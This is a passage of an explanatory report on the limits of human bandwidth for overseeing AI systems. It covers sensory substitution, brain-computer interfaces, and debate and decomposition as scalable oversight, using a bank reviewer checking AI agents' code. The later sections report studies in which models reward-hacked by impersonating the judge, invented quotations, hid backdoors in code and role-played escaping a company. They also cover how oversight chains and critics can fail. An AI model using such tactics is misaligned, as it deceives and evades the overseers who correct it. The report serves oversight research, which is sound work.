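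Sighted people also learn such codes slowly. In *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Moon, Park and colleagues (2026) taught 63 blindfolded adults to recognise 23 simple shapes, each an 8-by-8 picture played as a one-second sound. People who learned the shapes in stages studied for 53 minutes, compared with 63 minutes for the others, and their correct answers came 3.8 seconds after the sound instead of 5.1. Identifying one of 23 shapes conveys at most 4.5 bits, so even the faster group stayed below 1 bit per second when the length of the sound is included.

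Blind people can already learn the shape of an E by touch, so The vOICe let them hear a distinction they could already learn another way. Faces are closer to a new distinction, because people blind from birth have little experience of face shapes and recognise others by cues such as their voices. In *Congenitally blind adults can learn to identify face-shapes via auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) taught experienced users to identify cartoon faces by sound, and the users could apply some of what they had learned to new faces. *The Sound of Vision Project* describes seven other people, also blind from birth, who could sort pictures that included body shapes with about 80 per cent accuracy after some 70 hours of training. These distinctions were new to the learners, but their teachers already knew them and could see the pictures and correct mistakes.

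Despite such results, blind people had not adopted these devices by 2021, according to *Analysis and Validation of Cross-Modal Generative Adversarial Network for Sensory Substitution*. Moon and colleagues still list the effort of learning as a major obstacle.

### Reading speech from pictures

A speech spectrogram is a picture of sound, with time on the horizontal axis, frequency on the vertical axis and darker patches where there is more energy. In the 1940s researchers hoped that deaf people could learn to read speech from it. Gabrys recounts in *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* (1990) that the first trainees learned about four words an hour, and that knowing some words did not help them learn others. At that rate, 1,000 words would take 250 hours. In a later study, people learned 50 words from one speaker over 22 sessions. They then scored 91 per cent on new words from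 the same speaker and 76 per cent on the words they had learned when a different speaker said them.

The speech scientist Victor Zue taught himself to read speech from spectrograms by studying them for an hour a day over several years. After more than 2,000 hours, he could identify about 85 per cent of the sounds in continuous speech, whoever was speaking. This disproved a 1968 claim by a group of speech researchers that no amount of training would let people decode speech by eye. But reading spectrograms remained slow. An experienced reader who practised for speed cut the time per sound from about 12 seconds to about 3, while a person talking at 160 words a minute produces roughly ten sounds a second.

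Spectrograms are hard to learn because people see boundaries in the wrong places. A "d" and a "g" may look the same and differ only in how they bend the vowel next to them. Learners see the consonant and the vowel as separate objects, so they don't look for the difference in the vowel. Gabrys tested this with artificial spectrograms and found that misleading boundaries made the patterns harder to learn. The difference is easy to see once someone points it out. Zue worked out rules for reading spectrograms and taught them to other people, who needed about 40 hours of practice instead of 2,000.

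People used to learn to sex day-old chicks through years of trial and error, but the skill became much quicker to teach once researchers found a simple rule about which contour to look for. Similar rules for reading activations could help the bank's reviewer in the same way. But Zue was an expert in phonetics looking for sounds that people can already hear, so his readings could be checked against the recording. The reviewer would have no such recording for an unfamiliar machine concept.

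### Words on the skin

People can also receive speech by touch. In Tadoma, a method for people who are deaf and blind, the listener rests a hand on the speaker's face and neck and feels the lips, breath and voice. After years of practice, users understand about 80 per cent of the key words in slow to normal speech. In *Acquisition of 500 English Words through a TActile Phonemic Sleeve (TAPS)* (2020), Tan, Reed and colleagues put the rate of conversation at 60 to 80 words a minute.

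Tan and colleagues built a sleeve intended to match this, with 24 small vibrating devices on the forearm. A computer converts speech or text into phonemes, the 39 basic sounds of English, and the sleeve gives each one its own vibration pattern. Consonant patterns stay in one place, while most vowel patterns move along or around the arm. Twenty people trained on 500 words for 4.5 to 8 hours and then recognised 72 per cent of them on average. With two-word phrases, trained users got 75 per cent of the words right at an effective rate of 30 to 35 words a minute (Reed, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *Identification of Words and Phrases Through a Phonemic-Based Haptic Display*).

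Free conversation was harder. In *Tactile Speech Communication* (2024), two of the most experienced users sent each other typed messages through their sleeves for 13 hours spread over 45 days. They understood 73 per cent of the messages, at about one a minute.

An older kind of device gives the skin something closer to the raw sound by vibrating each part of the arm or hand for a different band of pitch. After nearly 200 hours with one of these, a user could recognise only 8.8 per cent of a 1,000-word vocabulary. The phoneme sleeve is easier to learn largely because a computer has already done the difficult part of deciding which sounds the speaker made. If the computer mistakes "fifteen" for "fifty", the wearer feels a clear "fifty". A reviewer wearing a sleeve that reported on the agents would have the same problem. She could learn the patterns because another program had already interpreted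 the activations, but she couldn't tell from the sleeve when that program was wrong.

The raw-sound approach is improving, but *Spectral peak picking improves tactile speech perception* (2025) tested only single phonemes, because learning words or sentences this way can take months.

### Adding a sense

The feelSpace belt, which vibrates on whichever side of the waist faces north, is the clearest case of a device that adds a distinction the body doesn't already make. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023), 27 people wore the belt for six weeks, about nine hours a day. They and a control group of 26 people without belts then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours.

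With the belt switched off, the belt group pointed north with a median error 80 degrees smaller than the control group's, but nobody had told the control group where north was, so they were guessing. The other tasks are a better test of whether the new sense is useful. With the belt on, wearers pointed towards buildings about 10 degrees more accurately than the control group and reached a destination 44 seconds faster. Schmidt and colleagues class these effects as small.

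*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025) describes a display that uses tiny doses of laser light to control thousands of individual light-sensitive cells in the eye, and can produce a colour that people don't otherwise see. An extra colour would give designers one more way to mark something on a screen, though viewers would still have to learn what it meant.

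| Method | Training | Upper limit on rate, bits per second | New distinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading spectrograms | 2,000 hours, or 40 with rules | under 2 | No |
| Phoneme sleeve | 4.5 to 8 hours for 500 words | about 3 | No |
| Tadoma | Years | about 12 | No |
| The vOICe, letter test | 73 hours | 0.2 | No |
| The vOICe, faces | Not comparable | Not measured | Yes, for people blind from birth |
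| Compass belt | Six weeks | Not measured | Yes |

The Tadoma figure comes from *Tactile Speech Communication*. The other figures are calculated as if every answer were correct, so the true rates are lower. The calculation for the sleeve is the same as for a typist, with one bit per character.

None of these studies connected a display to an AI model's activations. The case for trying it rests on the brain's ability to adapt. Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, argue that the brain will work to decode any signal that reflects something relevant in the outside world. Their listed affiliations include a company that makes vibrating wristbands. One of their examples is an early device, a chair that pressed a camera's picture into a blind person's back with 400 movable tips. People learned better when they could point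 the camera themselves and feel the picture change.

A display for activations could use that idea. The reviewer might alter a payment, feel how the agents' activations changed, and see whether the agents still held the payment back. She might learn to sense an unusual pattern before she could describe it. But a wristband with four motors can't convey thousands of numbers at once, so someone would have to choose a few quantities to display, and she would learn nothing about the rest.

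### From the brain to the computer

A brain-computer interface records brain activity, and a computer works out what the person is trying to do. In a 2021 system, a paralysed person imagined writing by hand and the computer produced 90 characters a minute, which Zheng and Meister count as 1.5 bits per second. A 2023 system decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second by the same method. Newer systems may be faster. These speeds are a great improvement for someone who can't speak, but they are no more than half the speed of a good typist.

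Devices that need no surgery are much slower. Pino, Vrailas and Kouroupetroglou (2026), in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, asked 48 people to click on circles of different sizes, using first a mouse and then a headband with six electrodes. They calculated the rate for each device as

log₂(d/w + 1) ÷ t

where d is the distance to the target, t is the time taken and w measures how widely the clicks scattered. If the target is 15 times as far away as w, for example, reaching it is worth log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A person who takes 0.8 seconds scores 5 bits per second, and a person who takes 10 seconds scores 0.4.

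| Task | Mouse, bits per second | Headband, bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Two targets in a line | 6.03 | 0.35 |
| Eight targets in a circle | 5.17 | 0.43 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the headband, because the participants were skilled with a mouse but had practised with the headband for little more than an hour. Users clicked by tensing their jaws and moved the pointer with their foreheads and eyes, so most of the signal came from muscles rather than the brain. Other head-worn devices have scored between 0.12 and 0.82 bits per second in studies that Pino and colleagues cite.

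With an ideal code, even the headband could send a day's verdicts at the bank, which take 114 bits, in under five minutes. The reviewer needs a faster output only when she has more to express than verdicts, such as an explanation to the agents of what she wants.

### From the computer to the brain

The great success in the other direction is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the nerve of the inner ear. Tan and colleagues write that many adults with one can understand speech well through the implant alone. Sight has proved harder to restore. According to Striem-Amit and colleagues, a retinal implant with about 1,500 pixels let users see at 20 feet only what a normal eye could see at 1,000 feet, a worse result than with The vOICe. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that every patient with a retinal implant of this kind was still legally blind and that the main companies had gone out of business.

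They suggest the simpler remedy of having a computer describe the important parts of a scene aloud, since people take in so little of it anyway. This would spare the patient an operation, but the computer would decide what was important. That may suit a blind person who asks for the way to the door, but an overseer looking for something the computer has overlooked or concealed should be more cautious.

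Implants can also produce sensations of touch, and Jiang cites a study in which this feedback helped a person control a robotic arm. None of these devices has put a concept or a skill into anyone's head, and Jiang doubts that more electrodes alone could transfer physical skills. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, hearing and years of practice, and copying the activity into another brain would not supply the hands, hearing or practice. Stimulation might still help people learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract ideas into the brain, the question that matters most for a reviewer trying to learn a machine concept.

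### Would a faster connection help people control AI?

In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, described its long-term purpose as a high-bandwidth link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. He saw output as the obstacle: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." If people could express far more of what they want, AI systems could follow human will more closely.

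The blogger niplav (2021) could find no detailed account of how brain-computer interfaces would make AI safer, so *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* presents the best case it can. A person with an implant might hold more items in working memory, look up facts while thinking, or rate possible outcomes quickly enough to train an AI system on human values. An overseer might even follow a system's reasoning as it happened and catch a bad plan before the system acted on it.

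Zheng and Meister reply that people do not have a large store of thoughts waiting to be expressed. A person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and they believe this creates an illusion of being able to have them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well.

Jiang takes this prediction seriously but notes that all the measurements behind it come from people using their bodies in ordinary ways, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. The size of any such stream is still unknown. Jiang expects an implant to bring real gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, and much smaller gains later, when the limit would be how fast a person forms and confirms intentions.

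Confirmation matters because the brain prepares many words and actions that the person never chooses. An implant might detect "reject" when the reviewer was only considering it. If the bank acted on every such signal, it would act on decisions she hadn't made, but waiting for her to confirm each one would bring the process back to her normal speed. The signals might still be useful as warnings that a reviewer needs a break, since Jiang lists tiredness, attention and the brain's response to errors among the things that better implants could detect.

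Suppose an implant did speed up communication. How much faster would the reviewer work? If communication takes up a share p of her time and the implant makes it s times faster, her overall speed rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

She spends about three minutes reading a change and perhaps two seconds entering a verdict, so p is about 0.01 for output alone, and even an instant connection would make her only 1 per cent faster. Faster input could help more. If she spent half of the three minutes taking in the text and half thinking about it, input ten times as fast would make her 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant input would make her no more than twice as fast. niplav points out that a twofold advantage disappears as soon as the AI system becomes twice as fast or capable.

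The researcher Carl Shulman likewise places the bottleneck in the speed of human thought. His *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023) replies to *We have to Upgrade*, a forum post arguing that people can have a good future only if they become superintelligent too. The post gives rough guesses of 15 years for this to happen and six years until people lose control of AI. Shulman thinks the available enhancements would let people keep up for a few weeks or months at most, after which a combined human and machine would effectively be an AI system. Enhancement could still help if it came early enough to improve people's first decisions about powerful AI.

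Shulman also warns against letting an AI system that people don't trust read from and write to their brains. A trustworthy system would understand its users well enough through speech. niplav adds that people have long experience of resisting manipulation through words, but their brains have no comparable defence against direct interference with neurons. An implant that only reads the brain would be safer, although a hostile system could still use it to learn how its overseer thinks. Shulman does see one important use for mind-reading, which could let the leaders of rival countries verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty.

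Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), object to relying on human enhancement mainly because it would take too long. On their book's website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers "No." It compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could never have competed with the Model T. Screens already deliver words to the brain very efficiently, so an implant would have to connect new information with what a person already knows and believes, and scientists are far from being able to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to become smarter, because smarter people might find a way out of the danger, but they don't expect enhanced people to keep pace with unrestrained AI.

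These last two objections don't depend on what Musk believes about the brain. Even if people could send a thousand bits per second, they would still need time to think, and engineers would still have to finish the implants before the AI systems outgrew them.

### A test that could decide

Much of the dispute is about facts, and an experiment could settle part of it. Researchers could give people code changes they had never seen, half of them faulty, and measure

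I(verdict; truth) ÷ time

This measures how many bits per second a person's verdicts carry about which changes are faulty. It leaves out anything the device transmits that doesn't improve those verdicts. A perfect reviewer who took three minutes per change would score 1 bit in 180 seconds, or about 0.006 bits per second. Entering the verdict would take her only about two seconds more, so slow output is not the main problem on this task, contrary to Musk's claim.

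The researchers would also need a second task in which people passed on something they already knew, such as a memorised paragraph. The researchers could then repeat both tasks with interfaces of increasing capacity and compare the results with how the same people performed using speech, screens and keyboards.

| Result as capacity grows | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Neither task goes much faster than with ordinary speech | Zheng and Meister |
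| Both get faster at first, then level off | Jiang |
| Passing on known text gets much faster, judging does not | Shulman |
| Both keep getting faster | Musk |

Testing Yudkowsky and Soares's view would take years of repeated measurements, because their view depends on whether people's scores rise as quickly as AI systems gain speed and ability. Even the last result in the table would not prove them wrong if AI systems improved faster than people's scores did.

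Researchers could begin the output half of the test without operating on healthy people. Some people with paralysed hands can still speak, and any who already have implants could do each task once by implant and once by voice. The input half would have to wait for an implant that conveys text or ideas faster than reading does.

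## Asking people for fewer judgements: debate and decomposition

If no interface will let the reviewer take in all the agents' work, the bank can ask her for fewer judgements and try to settle more with each one. Researchers call the general problem of getting reliable verdicts from people on work too large or difficult for them to check directly "scalable oversight". One approach, decomposition, splits a question until each part is small enough for a person to answer. Another, debate, has two AI systems argue until their disagreement comes down to a single point a person can settle.

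### Splitting a question into parts

The reviewer can't work out in three minutes whether a change to the payment software is safe, but she could split the question into smaller ones, such as whether the change touches customers' accounts and whether every transfer still balances. She could give each question to an assistant, who could split it again. In iterated amplification, a scheme proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the assistants are AI systems. Engineers train a new system to produce on its own the answers that the reviewer reached with her assistants' help. Copies of the new system then help her with harder questions.

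It matters how much the overseer sees at once. A high-bandwidth overseer gets a whole task in ordinary language and has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only short messages from a fixed set and passes everything else on unread. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Picking one message takes about 27 bits from the smaller set and 100 from the larger, or roughly two and seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000.

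Limiting the overseer to a small set of possible messages is a defence against manipulation. Among all the texts she could read, there may be a misleading argument or a threat that would turn her against the bank. The same text might also work on AI systems that have learned to imitate her, and they could pass it on to one another. Nobody can test a person's reaction to every possible page. But a hundred people, dividing the messages between them and spending a second on each, could go through all 10⁸ in about 35 working days.

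A low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only small pieces of the work, can't use much of her judgement. A translator who sees three words at a time can't draw on the sense of the paragraph, and a reviewer who sees tiny parts of a program can't notice that the whole design looks odd. People would have to work out explicit rules for splitting each kind of question and combining the answers, even for questions such as what a customer really wants. A high-bandwidth overseer can rely on common sense, but nobody can test her on everything she might read.

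Splitting can also hide faults at either bandwidth. If the bank pays a customer twice only when a foreign transfer fails just before a public holiday, the currency, networking and calendar code may each be correct when checked separately. To find the fault, someone has to think to ask how they interact.

### Following one disagreement

Decomposition replaces one large judgement with many smaller ones. If every question is split into ten parts, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions, and a person or a machine has to answer them all. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two opponents choose one path through the resulting tree of questions, and the judge answers only the question at the end of it.

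*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with code review. One AI system writes a large change, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library (ready-made code that many programs share). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version is different from the one documented. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, without having to understand the rest of the change.

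### Checking one step in a trillion

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a judge can read and still be right about a computation made of simple yes-or-no steps, called gates. It uses a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every gate. The other, Bob, points to one gate he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate.

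Suppose the bank's rule for releasing a payment uses four gates. The customer has enough money, is below the daily limit and has an open account, but the payee is unknown and no manager has approved the payment. The correct answer is 0, for "do not release", but Alice claims that it is 1.

| Gate | What it combines | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough money AND below the limit | 1 | 1 |
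| 2 | Payee known OR manager approved | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 1 AND gate 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 3 AND account open | 0 | 1 |

Bob points to gate 2. The judge reads his choice, which takes 2 bits because there are four gates. She then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take another 3 bits, and sees that 0 OR 0 does not make 1. Alice could have put the false step at a different gate, but she couldn't have avoided one, because the final answer is correct if every gate's value follows from its inputs. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no faulty gate to point to.

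The same method works for a computation *f* with any number of gates, *s*:

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3

Debate query complexity (DQC) is the smallest number of bits a judge has to read to be sure of deciding correctly. For a computation with 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the bound is 43 bits, which a person could read in about four seconds at 10 bits per second. Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. One machine, Alice, writes out a trillion values, and another, Bob, checks them.

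There is also a lower bound on how much the judge must read, which is about log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, has fewer than 2^ℓ places where she might look. If that is less than *n*, there is some bit she never looks at, and her verdict would stay the same even if changing that bit changed the correct answer. Choosing at random where to look lowers the bound by at most about three bits, even if she accepts being wrong a third of the time.

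Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the problems a debate can settle with O(log *n*) queries are exactly those in a very large class called PSPACE/poly. Here *n* is the length of the input, and O(log *n*) queries means that the number of bits the judge reads grows no faster than a fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, however long it has to run. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The suffix "/poly" means that the computer also gets some stored help, which may depend on the input's length but not on its content.

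Some of these problems take far too many steps for Alice to write out. She states what the computer's memory held halfway through, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one step is left, which takes only 1,000 rounds even for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. Checking the record of these rounds is a computation small enough for Alice to write out, and Bob points to one faulty gate in it.

The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. For a computation with 10¹⁸ gates, 63 bits are guaranteed to be enough, which is still very few. The judge may also need very little memory. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) proves that for every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, a judge with a fixed amount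 of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can check a debate, although this judge has to read the messages as they arrive.

### When nobody can find the fault

The 43-bit guarantee assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob always finds a false step if there is one. Real debaters have limits that a dishonest opponent can exploit. Alice might defend a false conclusion with 1,000 supporting claims, one of them false, and make the claims so hard to check that neither debater can tell which. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong and still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim to dispute. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Such arguments arose unplanned in early debate experiments, which suggests that they may be common, according to the 2025 paper.

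Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in that paper, shifts the job of finding the fault from Bob to Alice. Alice still splits her conclusion into claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them knows which claim is false, she can't reliably show that any of his estimates is wrong, and he wins on average. Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but he doesn't have to solve a problem that neither of them can solve.

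The drawback is that some true arguments lose. Suppose Alice's argument depends on 1,000 independent claims, all of them true. If Bob gives each claim a probability of 0.999, the whole argument gets 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, yet Alice can hardly prove that 0.999 is too low for any single claim. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.) For the payment software, Alice could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one of them would matter little. If a good change has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it along with the bad ones, which makes more work for the bank but is safer than accepting both.

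### Questions without agreed steps

Cross-examination also needs steps that everyone checks by the same rule. Nobody disputes that 0 OR 0 is 0, but no such rule settles whether the agents' new lending policy is fair. Debaters could break that question into factual ones, such as how often the policy rejects applicants from each district and how much of the difference income explains. They might agree on every answer and still disagree about how large a difference is acceptable. Bob would then have no false step to point to, and the judge would have to decide by her own values.

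The theory can allow for this by treating a person's answer to a small question as correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many such questions a debate about values would need. People also make mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that a protocol may be safe when the judge's errors are random but unsafe when they are systematic. Asking again, or asking several people, reduces random errors. But if the judge always gets the same one in 1,000 small questions wrong, a tree of a million questions would contain about 1,000 of these, and a dishonest debater would need to steer the debate to only one.

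An unfamiliar machine concept causes a different problem. Suppose the agents hold back a payment because it has a property, Q, that engineers have no word for. A debate can establish that the model computed a high value for Q. The computation is all arithmetic, so if the claimed value is wrong, Bob can point to one faulty multiplication and the reviewer can check it with a calculator. She would then know what the model computed, but not whether Q is a good reason to hold back a payment. If the debaters argued about that, their arguments might rely on Q or on other concepts she doesn't have.

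*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes the hope that a judge could sometimes assess an argument's logical structure even when its claims are too specialized for her. Structure shows whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but she would also need to know whether the premises are true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) warns that on some questions, each side's best strategy may produce arguments too complex for the judge to follow, so that the debate ends in a stalemate.

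### Debates before human judges

Many of debate's early successes depended on information that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters who could read a science-fiction story argued over a question about it before judges who could not. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and the human judges were more accurate. But the debaters could quote the story, which gave the judges evidence they would otherwise have lacked. The bank's reviewer can already open any file, but there is too much code for her to review and she can't understand some of it.

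For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In five experiments with a total of 507 people, participants chose the statement they believed, went through one of several procedures and chose again. In the debate procedure, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, with no hidden text to draw on. In the comparison procedure, called consultancy, a single AI system argued for one of the statements and the participant could ask it questions.

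| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements from debate alone and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. Debate moved people towards the truth but did not make them reliable. With debate alone, the number of people who were right rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. The first score is below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, and the second is close enough to 50 per cent that chance could explain the difference. A verdict that is right 57.6 per cent of the time carries less than 0.02 bits of information about which statement is true. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct more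 often, at 75 per cent, but only about 28 per cent of verdicts were that confident. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the topics checked them.

These debates would not save the bank much reading either. Six turns of 100 words take about two and a half minutes to read, while one of the agents' changes and its explanation take about three. Judging a debate on each of the day's 10,000 changes would take 53 full-time readers instead of 66. Debate saves a lot of time only if the disputed work is far longer than the debate, or if the bank holds debates on a sample of changes and uses the verdicts to train the agents. Training on a sample can correct a common fault, but the sample would probably miss a single harmful change.

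People may also defer to a system they believe knows better. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an old model. The model alone got 75 per cent right, but people who consulted it got only 69 per cent. Those who also read short AI-written arguments for both answers got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, and then checked them online. Checking made them more confident in the model's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Half also received the model's suggestions for what to look up, with no overall benefit.

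Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI system outperformed both the system alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked with the system longer were right less often. This suggests that many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the system's. This strategy raises scores while people know some things the system doesn't, but it can't catch the system's mistakes about things they don't know.

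### Debates before AI judges

The bank could replace the human judge with a weaker AI model that it trusts more than its agents. Debate helps such judges less consistently. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which could be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3 to 47.5. These models probably knew many of the facts already and had less to learn from a debate than people did.

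When a panel of AI judges built from copies of one model discussed a debate, those in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and judges who were right gave up their answer more often than judges who were wrong corrected theirs. Panels that mixed different models did better, but those judges also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy. A bank that ran seven copies of the same checker would pay more without getting seven independent opinions.

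Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and also acted as critic of that solution, free to agree or disagree with it, and the weaker model judged. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

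The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, judges checked much less once it had spoken and treated its opinion as evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the bank could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. It could also keep the debate short, because one independent critique gave almost all the benefit and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

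Training makes a judge's weaknesses more dangerous, because a system rewarded according to the judge's verdicts may learn to fool the judge, which is a form of reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them.

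Adding a critic, trained alongside the solver, largely prevented this. Debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers, which reached 77.3 per cent. Accuracy then stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the right answers are unknown.

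In early runs, the critics won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 150 words. A subtle error may take more words than that to explain. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach systems to fool the judge unless developers restrict the debaters.

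Winning debates and being right are therefore separate measures. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tests how closely they are related by generating several arguments and keeping the ones that win most. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, adding a critic made answers more accurate, but selecting for more successful critics improved accuracy little further.

### Overseers for the overseers

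If a weak judge can oversee a somewhat stronger system, people might build a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested oversight and estimate how often it would work. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model tried to get round oversight and others tried to stop it. They then fitted lines relating skill at each role to general ability.

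They measured general ability in Elo points from a public ranking based on which model's answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. The table gives the estimated chance that a chain of overseers succeeds across a gap of this size, using the number of steps that works best for each game.

| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
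|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win a judge over to the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers and eliminate them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a company in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's figure of 51.7 per cent is far higher than those for the other games but only slightly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. The estimates fall further as the gap widens. The reviewer's job is closest to Backdoor Code, in which general ability helped attackers more than defenders, mainly because stronger models more often produced a back door that worked. Their working back doors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

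Each step in a chain adds a chance of failure. If each of three steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. Extra steps can still help because each overseer then faces a smaller gap in ability, and they help most in games where overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. These estimates are rough because the models are old, they misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, and the calculation treats each step as independent. A checker deceived by an earlier system might pass its mistakes up the chain, making success less likely than the calculation suggests.

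### What the reviewer still has to trust

Suppose the bank has agents write the changes, critics attack them and AI judges decide, while the reviewer sees a few disputed points a day. She could easily keep up, but she would be trusting the critics to report the faults they find. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even if they don't, two copies of one model may overlook the same fault, in which case she would see no dispute about it.

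She can test the critics with planted faults. If a critic finds all of 300 randomly chosen planted faults, she can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of faults of that kind, by the same calculation as for testing a learned rule. The test gives her little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody at the bank could think of planting. A critic that recognised the planted faults might also work harder on them than on real ones.

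She also has to trust the record. In the theorem, the judge reads the input directly, so neither debater can lie about it for long. At the bank, she will probably rely on another program to find out which library version is installed or which account a payment came from. The agents must not be able to alter that program, and the code under debate must be the code that goes live.

Finally, someone has to choose the question, because even an honest debate answers only the question it is given. With an open question such as "Is this change safe?", the critic can raise anything, but the debate will again include steps that have no agreed rules for checking them. A narrow question, such as whether every transfer balances, is much easier to settle. If the bank can state the question precisely enough, it may be able to replace the AI judge with a small program that checks every step by fixed rules.

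## Proofs and code that machines write and machines check

Mathematicians already use a small program of this kind. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write out an argument so precisely that a computer can check every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In 2026 AI systems began writing Lean proofs far faster than anyone can read them, so mathematicians now receive more correct work than they can absorb.

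### How a proof assistant works

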